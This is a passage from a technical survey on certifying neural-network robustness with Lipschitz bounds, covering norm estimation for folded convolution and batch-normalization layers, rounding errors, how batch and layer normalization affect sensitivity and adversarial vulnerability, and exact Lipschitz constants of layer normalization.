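The matrix of a convolution is usually too large to write out. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Power iteration avoids this because it only needs to apply the layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues run it on a convolution and its BN layer together:

1. Draw a random array u with the shape of the layer's input and scale it to length 1.
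2. Pass u through the convolution and the BN scaling, without any biases, to obtain v = DWu.
3. Compute the gradient of ½‖v‖² with respect to u. This equals (DW)ᵀDWu and, scaled to length 1, becomes the next u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The length of v approaches ‖DW‖.

Automatic differentiation, which deep learning software already provides, handles the third step, so the method needs no special treatment for padding or for strides (the step size with which a kernel moves over the image). During training, one round per step is usually enough, because the weights change slowly and each step can start from the previous step's u. That round takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) uses a related method that finds several of the largest singular values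 at once and removes the biases by subtracting the layer's output for an all-zero input.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so its estimate can guide training but cannot be used for certification. The norm is the largest value of ‖DWu‖ over all u of length 1, so the value at one particular u cannot exceed it. Suppose a merged layer has singular values 1 and 0.95, and the first u has equal components in both singular directions. The first estimate is 0.975, and ten more rounds raise it to 0.994. Over 50 such layers, the remaining error makes the product bound 24% too low and the certified radius 32% too large.

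Tsuzuku and colleagues add a correction to the estimate based on how much it changed in the last round. For a single random start, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% probability that the corrected value is an upper bound. With 128 independent starts, the probability that the largest corrected value is not an upper bound is below 10⁻¹².

### A safe upper bound

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above and needs no probability argument. It starts from the merged matrix M = DW and repeatedly multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose:

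A₀ = M, Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁.

Each step squares all singular values. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After n steps, therefore,

‖M‖ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

For the layer with singular values 1 and 0.95, the bound is 1.38 before the first step, 1.16 after one step and 1.0006 after five. All three values are above the layer's spectral norm of 1, so stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound.

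The Frobenius norm of M alone would also be safe, but it is usually too loose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found that such simple formulas overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all layers, these overestimates raised the product bound by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

For convolutions, fast versions of Gram iteration assume that the image wraps around at its edges. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found large errors when they applied such methods to other kinds of padding, and the errors grew with the number of channels. A zero-padded convolution can still be bounded safely, because it gives the same result as surrounding the image with enough zeros, applying the wrap-around convolution to the enlarged image and cropping the output. Adding zeros preserves the Euclidean norm and cropping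 cannot increase it, so the norm of the wrap-around convolution on the enlarged image is a valid upper bound.

Folding can produce layers of very different scale, which a certifier has to handle correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that a bug in an existing certifier led it to certify images that were not robust. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. Moving scale through a ReLU in this way leaves the function unchanged, but the bug made the computed Lipschitz constants very small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of length 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

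### Controlling the joint norm during training

Training can limit the norm of the merged layer rather than those of the convolution and BN separately. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. They clipped the norms of the convolutions in a ResNet-18 to 1 by lowering any larger singular value to 1. Without a constraint on BN, some convolutions together with their BN layers still had norms far above 1. In a smaller network, clipping the convolution to a lower norm made the norm of BN grow, and the joint norm fell only slightly.

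The table shows the average accuracy under three treatments of BN. The first attack, projected gradient descent, follows the gradient to search for an error within a fixed distance.

| Treatment of BN | Unchanged images | Projected gradient descent | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left free | 95.28% | 24.48% | 24.31% |
| Clipped by itself | 90.59% | 25.97% | 41.50% |
| Clipped together with the convolution | 94.63% | 25.02% | 33.77% |

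Joint clipping recovered most of the accuracy lost by clipping BN alone, as we would expect if the separate limits ruled out useful layers whose joint norm was small. However, it lost some of the robustness to Carlini and Wagner's attack. Part of the reason may be that the joint norms were still approaching 1. The joint method ran only every 500 training steps and made small corrections, so in practice it enforced a looser limit than its target. The results are accuracies under attack, which do not measure the radius either network could certify.

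### What folding leaves unchanged

Folding does not change the network's outputs, apart from rounding, so it cannot change the network's true Lipschitz constant or make it more robust. It only removes the looseness in the product bound that comes from bounding two adjacent affine maps separately. The looseness from separately bounding layers on either side of an activation function remains.

Folding also does not preserve orthogonality, a property that many 1-Lipschitz networks rely on. If W is orthogonal, then (DW)(DW)ᵀ = D², which is the identity only when every BN factor is 1. Some constructions that Brau and colleagues describe guarantee that W is orthogonal for any values of the learned parameters, but this guarantee does not cover a BN layer placed after W.

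Dividing the merged matrix by its norm would restore a Lipschitz constant of 1, but would often suppress much of the useful signal. In the example with nearly equal inputs, division reduces the matrix's singular values from 95 and 0.71 to 1 and 0.007. The layer would then shrink the sum of its inputs, which carries almost all the variation in the data, to less than 1% of its original size.

### Rounding differences after folding

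The folded and unfolded networks compute the same outputs in exact arithmetic, but computers round after most operations. Yvinec and colleagues measured the effect on small test networks with 1,000 outputs, and the absolute changes from folding summed to at most 10⁻⁶ across all outputs. Because of this small difference, a certificate for the folded network does not strictly apply to an unfolded one in use.

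BN can enlarge such rounding errors. Take a channel with mean 10, variance 0.0001 and gain 1. The unfolded network subtracts 10 from a value close to 10 and multiplies the difference by 95. The folded network computes a value close to 953 and subtracts 953. With 32-bit numbers, the possible results are about 0.00009 apart in the unfolded network and 0.00006 apart in the folded one. With 16-bit numbers, these gaps grow to about 0.7 and 0.5, which is comparable to the output's standard deviation of about 1. Folding changes the individual errors, but the loss of precision occurs without it too.

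Suppose rounding moves each score by at most e, both at the original image and at every changed image within the radius. A lead between two scores can then be wrong by 2e at each of the two images. For a measured margin m, the safe radius is

(m − 4e) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and e = 10⁻⁶, this reduces the radius by less than 0.000003. The difficulty is proving that a value of e holds for every relevant input, since measuring it on a few images does not establish a bound.

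A proof about the exact network need not hold for the deployed one, whose results depend on the precision and order of its operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This gap can be serious when an attacker designs the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested gave misleading results on these networks.

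Murray studied the same problem for Lipschitz certificates. In ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. This left the Lipschitz constants unchanged and the accuracy almost unchanged but greatly increased the rounding errors. A certifier that assumed exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and at least 24 of these certificates were false.

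A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding error, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are extremely close. Murray instead proves a bound on the rounding error over the whole region and subtracts it from the margin. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds the iteration's rounding error to the result. This took 19.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact arithmetic.

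Accounting for rounding lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on handwritten digits and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The analysis covers dense layers but does not yet account for rounding in unfolded BN layers or residual connections. For dense networks, the practical course is to fold BN first, round the merged weights to the deployment format, and then certify and deploy those same weights.

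## Batch normalization with live batch statistics and its effect on robustness

Classifiers normally run with frozen statistics, the stored running averages assumed in the last two sections. During training, BN instead uses live statistics, computed from the current batch. According to some theorems, BN makes a network smoother, while according to others it can make a network's sensitivity grow exponentially with depth. These theorems concern different functions, and most do not concern the one that a certificate covers.

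### Three kinds of sensitivity

A certificate depends on how much the output for one image changes when that image changes and the batch statistics stay fixed. With live statistics, each image's output depends on every image in the batch, so the Lipschitz constant has to be defined over whole batches. Training depends instead on how much the loss changes when the weights change.

Suppose a single channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, with mean 5 and variance 5, and the last value rises to 9. With frozen statistics, the last image's output rises by 0.45 and the others stay the same. With live statistics, it rises by only 0.11, but the other three outputs move by 0.08, 0.04 and 0.16. The Euclidean norm of the change across all four outputs is 0.21, less than half the value with frozen statistics, because recomputing the mean and variance cancels part of the change.

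Live BN is much more sensitive near a batch in which all images have the same value in a channel. The batch variance is then zero, so BN multiplies a small change that preserves the mean by its maximum factor of |γ|/√ε, which is 316 for gain 1 and the default ε. The Lipschitz constant of live BN must hold for all batches, including these, so it equals this maximum regardless of the running variance.

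### Sensitivity of the loss to the weights

The best-known claim that BN makes networks smoother comes from Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They add one BN layer after a fully connected layer, leave all weights as they are and compare the gradients of the loss. For one channel and a batch of n images, let g be the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs without BN, ĝ the same gradient with BN, and ŷ the vector of standardized outputs. They prove that

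‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (Σ gᵢ)²/n − (g · ŷ)²/n).

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all outputs equally or rescale them. BN cancels both changes when it standardizes the outputs. The factor in front exceeds 1 if the standard deviation σ is smaller than the gain, so the theorem guarantees a flatter loss only when σ is not too small. Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice. They also derive a similar bound for the gradient with respect to the weights.

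Santurkar and colleagues trained a VGG-type image classifier (a plain stack of convolutions) on CIFAR-10, which reached 83% test accuracy with BN and 80% without. Early in training, the gradient changed by almost two orders of magnitude less along the direction of a training step with BN than without. To test Ioffe and Szegedy's original explanation, that BN helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable, they added random noise after every BN layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The network still trained almost as well as with ordinary BN, although its layer inputs were less stable than in a network without BN.

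A loss that changes slowly with the weights can still change quickly with the input pixels. As an earlier section showed, BN(cWx) = BN(Wx) if we ignore ε. Multiplying W by 10 therefore leaves the outputs and their sensitivity to the image unchanged, but makes a given change to W have only a tenth of the effect. The smoothness that Santurkar and colleagues found helps explain why BN speeds up training, but it does not provide a bound for a certificate.

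### How live BN can drive two batches apart

Soleymani and colleagues study sensitivity to changes in the batch. They write a batch as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by a weight matrix and then divides every column by its length, which is BN without the mean subtraction, gain, shift and ε. The activations are linear, all matrices have size k × k, and every weight matrix is orthogonal, so the weights themselves amplify nothing. For any k ≥ 2 and any depth m, they prove that some choice of weights gives a Lipschitz constant of at least

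C · e^(cm),

where C and c are positive and do not depend on m. The proof constructs two nearby batches whose outputs end up far apart:

1. Start with a batch X whose columns have length 1 and point in almost the same direction, so that any two have an inner product of 1 − τ for a tiny τ. X has full rank, but its smallest singular value is only √τ.
2. Set that singular value to zero to obtain a second batch Y. The two batches are √τ apart, and Y is rank-deficient, meaning that its columns are linearly dependent.
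3. At each layer, choose a rotation after which BN spreads the columns of X further apart. An earlier theorem shows that a random rotation improves a determinant-based measure of this spread on average, so at least one rotation must do so. The improvement is at least a fixed factor per layer until the columns are nearly orthogonal.
4. Pass Y through the same layers. Rotating a matrix and rescaling its columns cannot raise its rank, so Y stays rank-deficient.
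5. After m layers, the smallest singular value of X exceeds a fixed constant. Every rank-deficient matrix is at least that far from X, so the two outputs are too.

A deeper network has more layers to spread the columns apart, so the starting distance τ can shrink exponentially with depth while the final distance stays above the same constant.

Without ε, even a single layer with BN has no finite Lipschitz constant, which is worse than the theorem's exponential bound. The smallest case is a batch of two examples and two features, with columns u and v. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the columns into (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. The second has length √τ, and BN stretches it to length 1. Swapping u and v moves the batch by 2√τ, but it flips the sign of the second output column, which therefore moves by 2, or 1/√τ times as far. For τ = 0.000001 the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as τ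 approaches 0.

The theorem limits the inputs to batches with an overall length between 1 and √k. This excludes batches that are close to zero as a whole, but still allows batches in which a single column becomes tiny after the rotation, as in the example.

Adding ε makes the constant finite, since each layer then has a constant of at most 1/√ε. Soleymani and colleagues write the proof without ε and state that the conclusion stays qualitatively the same with it. For example, if every weight matrix is the identity and one column is zero for all examples, each layer multiplies a sufficiently small change to that column by 1/√ε. With ε = 0.00001, two layers multiply the change by 100,000 and ten layers by 10²⁵.

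The result also holds with mean subtraction and with ReLU. For ReLU, the construction adds 2 to every channel, which keeps all values positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The next layer's mean subtraction then removes the shift.

Such pairs of batches appear to be rare. Soleymani and colleagues measured the amplification in networks with two features. It grew exponentially with depth for the constructed pair but stayed almost flat for random pairs of nearby batches, even at the 95th percentile.

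They also build a classifier that has a fixed margin on one batch but changes its answer after an exponentially small perturbation. However, this classifier gives one label to the whole batch, and the perturbation may alter every example in it. An attack on a deployed image classifier usually changes one image while the normalization statistics stay frozen.

The same construction gives an exponential lower bound on sensitivity to the weights. This is compatible with the theorem of Santurkar and colleagues because that theorem compares gradients at a single setting of the weights before and after adding one layer, while Soleymani and colleagues look for the worst pair of weight settings in a deep network.

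### Noise experiments on images

Soleymani and colleagues also tested whether networks with BN react more strongly to noise that raises an image's rank. When an image is treated as a matrix of pixel values, a few singular values usually account for most of it. Independent noise in every pixel adds many new singular directions, while noise in the singular values alone adds none. The researchers compared these two kinds of noise with random offsets to whole rows or columns.

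All four had the same length before the pixels were clipped to their valid range. For the 28 × 28 images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), noise of variance s² had length 28s, so a variance of 0.01 corresponds to a length of 2.8.

The tests used small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a pretrained 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, noise in the singular values generally reduced accuracy, confidence and margins more slowly than the other kinds of noise. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no accuracy figures. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with BN often stayed accurate at low noise and then deteriorated more sharply than matching networks without BN, which tended to lose accuracy gradually.

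These experiments are only weak evidence for the mechanism in the theorem. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with one row per example, whereas the experiments change the rank of a single image. Soleymani and colleagues also do not state whether BN used batch or running statistics. A pretrained classifier normally uses running statistics, and the theorem about live BN does not apply in that case. Finally, the row and column offsets did more damage than noise in the singular values, although they often left the effective rank of the images unchanged or lowered it, so an increase in rank cannot be the whole explanation.

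### When BN reduces the Lipschitz constant

Than, whose ResNet18 measurements appeared earlier, reaches the opposite conclusion from different premises. The theorem applies the product bound to a network in which each layer has a weight matrix, a normalization layer and an activation function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If all channels have large variances, every normalization layer has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and the bound falls exponentially with the number of layers.

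Than also shows that without normalization, the Lipschitz constants of some ReLU networks equal the product of their weight norms. The construction uses multiples of the identity matrix, padded or cut to fit each layer. Than's exponential reduction therefore comes from comparing an upper bound for all normalized networks with the worst unnormalized networks under the same weight limits.

| | Santurkar and colleagues | Soleymani and colleagues | Than |
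|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Layer outputs or weights | A whole batch, or the weights | One input |
| What responds | The training loss | The outputs for the whole batch | The output for that input |
| Statistics | Live | Live | Frozen |
| Weights | Arbitrary, with one BN layer added | Chosen for the worst case | Any within given norms |
| Variances | Reduction helped by large values | Nearly zero in some channel | Large in every channel |
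| Type of result | Upper bound on a gradient | Lower bound for constructed networks | Upper bound for all networks |

Soleymani and colleagues' theorem does not contradict Than's, because the first relies on very small standard deviations and the second assumes large ones.

A certificate computed with frozen statistics remains valid despite the exponential lower bound for live BN, because the Lipschitz constant of frozen BN already includes any amplification from a low-variance channel. In the two-feature example, freezing the statistics of the batch X would produce a BN factor of 1/√τ, which would appear in the norm of the merged layer. Than's theorem applies to frozen BN, but the bound from the merged layers is at least as tight.

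The certificate no longer applies if the deployed network recomputes its batch statistics. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that recompute them to adapt a classifier to noisy or blurred images. In such a system, an attacker who can add images to a batch could in principle change how another image is classified without altering that image.

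Live statistics may still help against ordinary attacks. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) report in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that adversarial images shift the inputs of BN layers, so the stored averages no longer fit them. When they replaced these averages with batch statistics at inference, networks with BN were no longer more vulnerable than networks without it. This result applies only to particular attacks, and the worst-case Lipschitz constant of live BN is still |γ|/√ε.

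### Attacks on networks with and without BN

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) used ordinary training for networks with and without BN and attacked them with projected gradient descent. One attack could change each standardized pixel value by up to 0.03, and the other could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.66 in the same units. The table also gives accuracy under random noise.

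| Data and network | BN | Unchanged images | Random noise | Attack limited per pixel | Attack limited in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | No | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% | 22.0% |
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer wide residual network | No | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
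| CIFAR-10, 28-layer wide residual network | Yes | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% | 8.3% |

BN raised the accuracy on unchanged images by one or two percentage points and lowered it in every other column. The drop ranged from 20 points for the length-limited attack on SVHN to about 1 point for the same attack on the wide residual network.

Galloway and colleagues compared the top-5 accuracy of four pairs of pretrained VGG networks on ImageNet, with one network in each pair using BN and the other not. Under attack, accuracy was 8.5 to 11.0 points lower with BN. Under random noise, it was higher with BN in three of the four pairs, so robustness to noise is not a reliable guide to robustness against attacks. On CIFAR-10, the deepest VGG network they could train without BN had 13 layers. Its accuracy under the per-pixel attack was 40.3%, compared with 28.5% for the same architecture with BN.

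Galloway and colleagues did not intend these tests as a formal security evaluation, but other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) observed higher accuracy but lower robustness. They attribute this to non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the class but that an attacker can easily alter.

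*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) is closer to the certification problem because it examines networks whose convolutions have clipped spectral norms. It reports that removing BN from these networks made them more robust to attacks but noticeably reduced their test accuracy. This is consistent with BN undoing limits on the preceding weights, as described earlier.

### Adversarial training without BN

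Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. BN can interfere with this because clean and attacked images produce different means and variances inside the network, and a single set of statistics fits neither group well. This problem is unrelated to BN's Lipschitz constant. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) identifies the mixture of clean and attacked images as an obstacle to robustness. It proposes separate BN layers for the two groups, or a layer such as group normalization that computes statistics from each image alone.

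Wang and colleagues trained 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet without any BN. They tested the networks with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The stronger test, AutoAttack, combines several attacks.

| Training | Unchanged images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with BN | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, with BN | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
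| Adversarial, without BN | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by only 2 points without BN, compared with 17 points with it, and the network without BN was also more robust. However, that network standardizes its weights in every layer, so BN is not the only difference between the two networks.

Mixed statistics may not explain the whole gain either. In a 26-layer network, Wang and colleagues replaced BN with instance normalization, which also avoids the mixture. Accuracy on unchanged images rose from 52.65% to only 56.78%, while the network without normalization reached 70.13%. Separate statistics were not enough to match the unnormalized network, though instance normalization may have drawbacks of its own.

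Wang and colleagues also measured quantities related to the two parts of a certificate, the margin and the sensitivity. On 500 validation images, removing BN from the adversarially trained 26-layer network raised the average margin between class probabilities from 0.32 to 0.47. A measure of how far an attack shifts the predicted probabilities fell from 4.93 to 3.00. Using separate BN layers instead lowered this measure to 1.12 but left the margin at 0.31. These figures suggest that removing BN improves both parts, but they are based on probabilities and averaged over particular attacks, while a certificate needs the margin between scores and a worst-case bound on sensitivity.

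The learned gains and shifts of BN can also affect robustness. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adversarial training of the BN layers alone can make an already trained CIFAR-10 network moderately robust, but fails when the other weights are random. Zeise and Vlaar, in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, study how different ways of training the BN layers affect the result of adversarial training. Summarizing this work, Vlaar (2025) notes that BN layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters.

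### From attack results to certified radii

If an attack finds a change of length d that makes the network misclassify an image, no valid certificate for that image can have a radius above d. The SVHN network with BN classified 1.6% of images correctly under the length-limited attack, so no method could give it a certified accuracy above 1.6% at a radius equal to the attack's length limit. The limit on certified accuracy for the network without BN was 22.0%.

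Attacks with a per-pixel limit give much looser upper bounds on Euclidean certified radii. An ImageNet classifier usually receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Changing every value by 8 brightness levels gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 12.2. A successful attack therefore guarantees only that the certified radius is at most 12.2, far above the radii of about 0.03 to 1.4 in the earlier examples.

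A failed attack does not give a lower bound on a network's robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network without BN was 22.45% accurate under projected gradient descent but 9.36% accurate under AutoAttack, and neither figure is a certified accuracy.

A network without BN still needs some control over its weights to get a useful certificate. Removing BN takes the BN factors out of the product bound but leaves the weight norms, which can be large. In a ten-layer ReLU network that Than trained without normalization, the layers' weight norms often grew well above 1.

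## Why layer normalization fails near zero variance

Layer normalization divides each input's features by their standard deviation. When the features are nearly equal, this divisor is close to zero, so layer normalization greatly magnifies the small differences between them. The stabilizer ε keeps this magnification finite, but with a gain of 1 the exact Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common default of 10⁻⁵. Training can lower this constant only through the gain. However, a certificate can use a much smaller factor around a particular input if the variance provably stays away from zero there.

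### The jump at equal features

An LN layer with two features, gain 1, shift 0 and no stabilizer maps (t, −t) to (1, −1) for every positive t and to (−1, 1) for every negative t, because the input has mean 0 and standard deviation |t|. The inputs (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) are 0.0028 apart, but their outputs are 2.8 apart, which is 1,000 times as far. For the inputs (t, −t) and (−t, t), this ratio is 1/|t|. It grows without limit as t approaches zero, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

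With n features, the same jump occurs at every vector whose entries are all equal. Without ε, every output has length √n, so two inputs on opposite sides of such a vector can have outputs 2√n apart, however close the inputs are. At a width of 768, which is common in transformers, that distance is about 55.

Adding the stabilizer ε to the variance replaces the jump at zero variance with a steep slope. Without ε, layer normalization maps (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1). With ε = 0.00001, it maps the same input to about (0.30, −0.30), which is still a magnification of about 300 times.

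### The exact constant

Let P be the matrix that subtracts the mean from every entry of a vector. Then Px is the vector of deviations, the variance is σ² = ‖Px‖²/n, and with s = √(σ² + ε) the layer computes Px/s. Changing the input changes both the numerator and the divisor. The gradient of σ² is 2Px/n, so the gradient of s is Px/(n·s), and the quotient rule gives the Jacobian

J = (1/s) · (P − (Px)(Px)ᵀ / (n·s²)).

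This matrix stretches input changes by different amounts depending on their direction:

- Adding the same number to every feature has no effect, because P removes it.
- Enlarging or shrinking all deviations in proportion, which is a change along Px, has a stretch of ε/s³. The two terms in the bracket nearly cancel here, leaving 1 − σ²/s² = ε/s².
- Every direction perpendicular to both of these has a stretch of 1/s. Such directions exist only with three or more features.

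The table gives the last two values for ε = 0.00001.

| Standard deviation σ | Stretch when rescaling the deviations | Stretch in other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 274 | 302 |
| 0 | 316 | 316 |

The stretch never exceeds 1/s, and s is smallest at constant vectors, where it equals √ε. The Jacobian at these vectors is P/√ε, which has norm 1/√ε, so the Lipschitz constant of LN with gain 1 is exactly 1/√ε for any width of at least two. This is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵, 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and a million for ε = 10⁻¹².

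With other gains, the exact constant is ‖ΓP‖/√ε, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. The simpler expression max |γⱼ|/√ε is an upper bound, and at width 768 it exceeds the exact constant by less than 0.1%.

Ordinary inputs can have zero variance. Suppose LN acts directly on a 16 × 16 patch of greyscale pixels, with values between 0 and 1, from the blank background of an image. All 256 outputs are zero. Raising one pixel by 1/255, the smallest possible change, moves its output from 0 to 1.23, so LN magnifies the change more than 300 times.

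The factors can also multiply across layers. If the shift is zero, LN maps a constant vector to the zero vector, which is also constant. Two consecutive LN layers therefore have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/ε, or 100,000 for the default ε, so the product bound is tight in this case.

### Why published constants differ

Some papers state that LN is not Lipschitz, while others derive finite Lipschitz constants that differ by a factor of several hundred. The papers use different formulas for LN and different ways of measuring length.

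*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang et al., 2023) defines LN without a stabilizer and correctly concludes that this version is not Lipschitz continuous. Its Jacobian is the one above with ε = 0. The paper reports that a single LN layer can make training severely unstable unless the learning rate starts low and rises gradually. It replaces LN with CenterNorm, which centers without dividing by the standard deviation, but its attention layer still rescales three sets of vectors to roughly unit length using a stabilizer. Every term in the paper's Lipschitz bound for that layer contains 1/√ε.

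Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, include ε and show that LN is Lipschitz. They measure a vector by its largest absolute entry, the maximum norm, and obtain the bound

max |γⱼ| · (n² − 2) / (n·√ε).

The paper describes this bound as loose, and a short argument confirms it. If no input feature changes by more than d, the Euclidean length of the input change is at most √n·d. With gain 1, the Euclidean length of the output change is then at most √n·d/√ε, so no single output can change by more than that. The maximum-norm Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √n/√ε, which is 8,764 at width 768, compared with about 243,000 for the published bound.

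Kim and colleagues also conjecture a smaller limit for one term in their derivation, which would bring the whole bound below 4/√ε. The conjecture fails for wide layers. One counterexample is an input with 768 features and variance 1.8ε. Its deviations from the mean are proportional to 29 for one feature, −1 for 398 features and 1 for the other 369. The maximum-norm stretch at this input is 5.7/√ε, above the conjectured bound.

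The proof sets aside constant vectors because layer normalization maps all of them to the same output. Still, layer normalization is steepest at these vectors in the Euclidean norm.

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) state in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* that LN is not Lipschitz without ε, and that with ε it has the constant n·max |γⱼ|/√ε. Their proof uses the maximum norm and rounds up the bound of Kim and colleagues. But in their bound for a transformer layer, they multiply this constant by spectral norms, which are Euclidean, and the exact Euclidean constant for LN has no factor of n. Each of their layers contains two LN operations, so at width 768 mixing the norms makes the bound 768², or about 590,000, times larger than necessary.

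Than's Euclidean bound for layer normalization is tight, although the lemma for batch normalization gave too large a value. Lemma 2 bounds the norm of the Jacobian by 1/√(σ² + ε), which is largest at zero variance, so the global Lipschitz constant is at most 1/√ε. For group normalization, Than adds the constants of all groups, which makes the bound 32 times too large for 32 groups. The groups don't share features, so the exact constant is the largest of their constants, which is again 1/√ε.

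| Source | Stabilizer | Norm | Bound for gain 1 | Value for n = 768, ε = 0.00001 | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | No | Euclidean | None | Infinite | Correct without ε |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Maximum | (n² − 2)/(n·√ε) | 243,000 | At least 27 times too large |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Maximum | n/√ε | 243,000 | At least 27 times too large |
| Than | Yes | Euclidean | 1/√ε | 316 | Exact |

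### Constructions that rely on the amplification

Theorists have designed transformers that use the steep part of LN on purpose. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. One of them uses LN with ε = 0 to turn a signal of ±δ into ±1, however small δ is:

1. Arrange the features so that each has an absolute value of at least δ and their mean is zero.
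2. Clip every feature to the range from −δ to δ. A small ReLU network can do this by computing ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x − δ) − δ. Every feature is now either δ or −δ.
3. Apply LN, which divides by a standard deviation of δ and returns 1 or −1.

The second step is necessary because LN can't be applied to only some of the features. The zero-mean condition must also be stronger, because clipping (2, −1, −1) to [−1, 1] gives (1, −1, −1), whose mean is no longer zero. Storing each value together with its negative, as the Cookbook does elsewhere, keeps the mean at zero after clipping.

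Yang and Chiang (2024) use such amplification to compare two numbers by subtracting one from the other and applying LN to enlarge the difference to ±1. Without a layer of this kind, one symbol can have only a limited effect on a transformer's output. Hahn (2020) showed that if all operations on individual positions are Lipschitz and the position embeddings are bounded, changing one symbol in a text of length N changes any output by at most a constant divided by N.

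A positive ε limits how much LN can amplify small differences. With the default ε of 10⁻⁵, LN turns ±0.001 into ±0.30 but ±0.000001 into only ±0.0003. A network can still amplify tiny differences by a factor of up to about 316 with one LN layer, and by more if it applies several in turn. These examples are hand-built networks, so they don't show how often trained transformers amplify differences this way.

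### A smaller constant away from zero variance

Inputs with almost no variance determine the global Lipschitz constant, but a certificate for one input only has to consider that input's neighbourhood. Since σ = ‖Px‖/√n and P never lengthens a vector, an input change Δx changes σ by at most ‖Δx‖/√n. With 768 features, a change of length 5 changes σ by at most 5/27.7 = 0.18. If σ starts at 1, it stays at or above about 0.82, so LN stretches changes in this neighbourhood by a factor of at most about 1.22.

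In general, within a distance r of an input with standard deviation σ, the Lipschitz constant for gain 1 is at most

1 / √((σ − r/√n)² + ε), as long as r is below σ√n.

With three or more features, this local constant is exact, because shrinking all deviations from the mean proportionally lowers σ by the full r/√n. The limit σ√n is the distance from the input to the nearest constant vector. When r exceeds this distance, the region contains a point with zero variance and the bound returns to 1/√ε. The table shows this for n = 768, σ = 1 and ε = 0.00001.

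| Distance r | Lowest possible σ | Local constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 39 |
| 28 | 0 | 316 |

Wider layers tolerate larger changes at the same σ. But with 48 features and σ = 1, the nearest constant vector is only 6.9 away, and a change of length 5 can reduce σ by a factor of 3.6.

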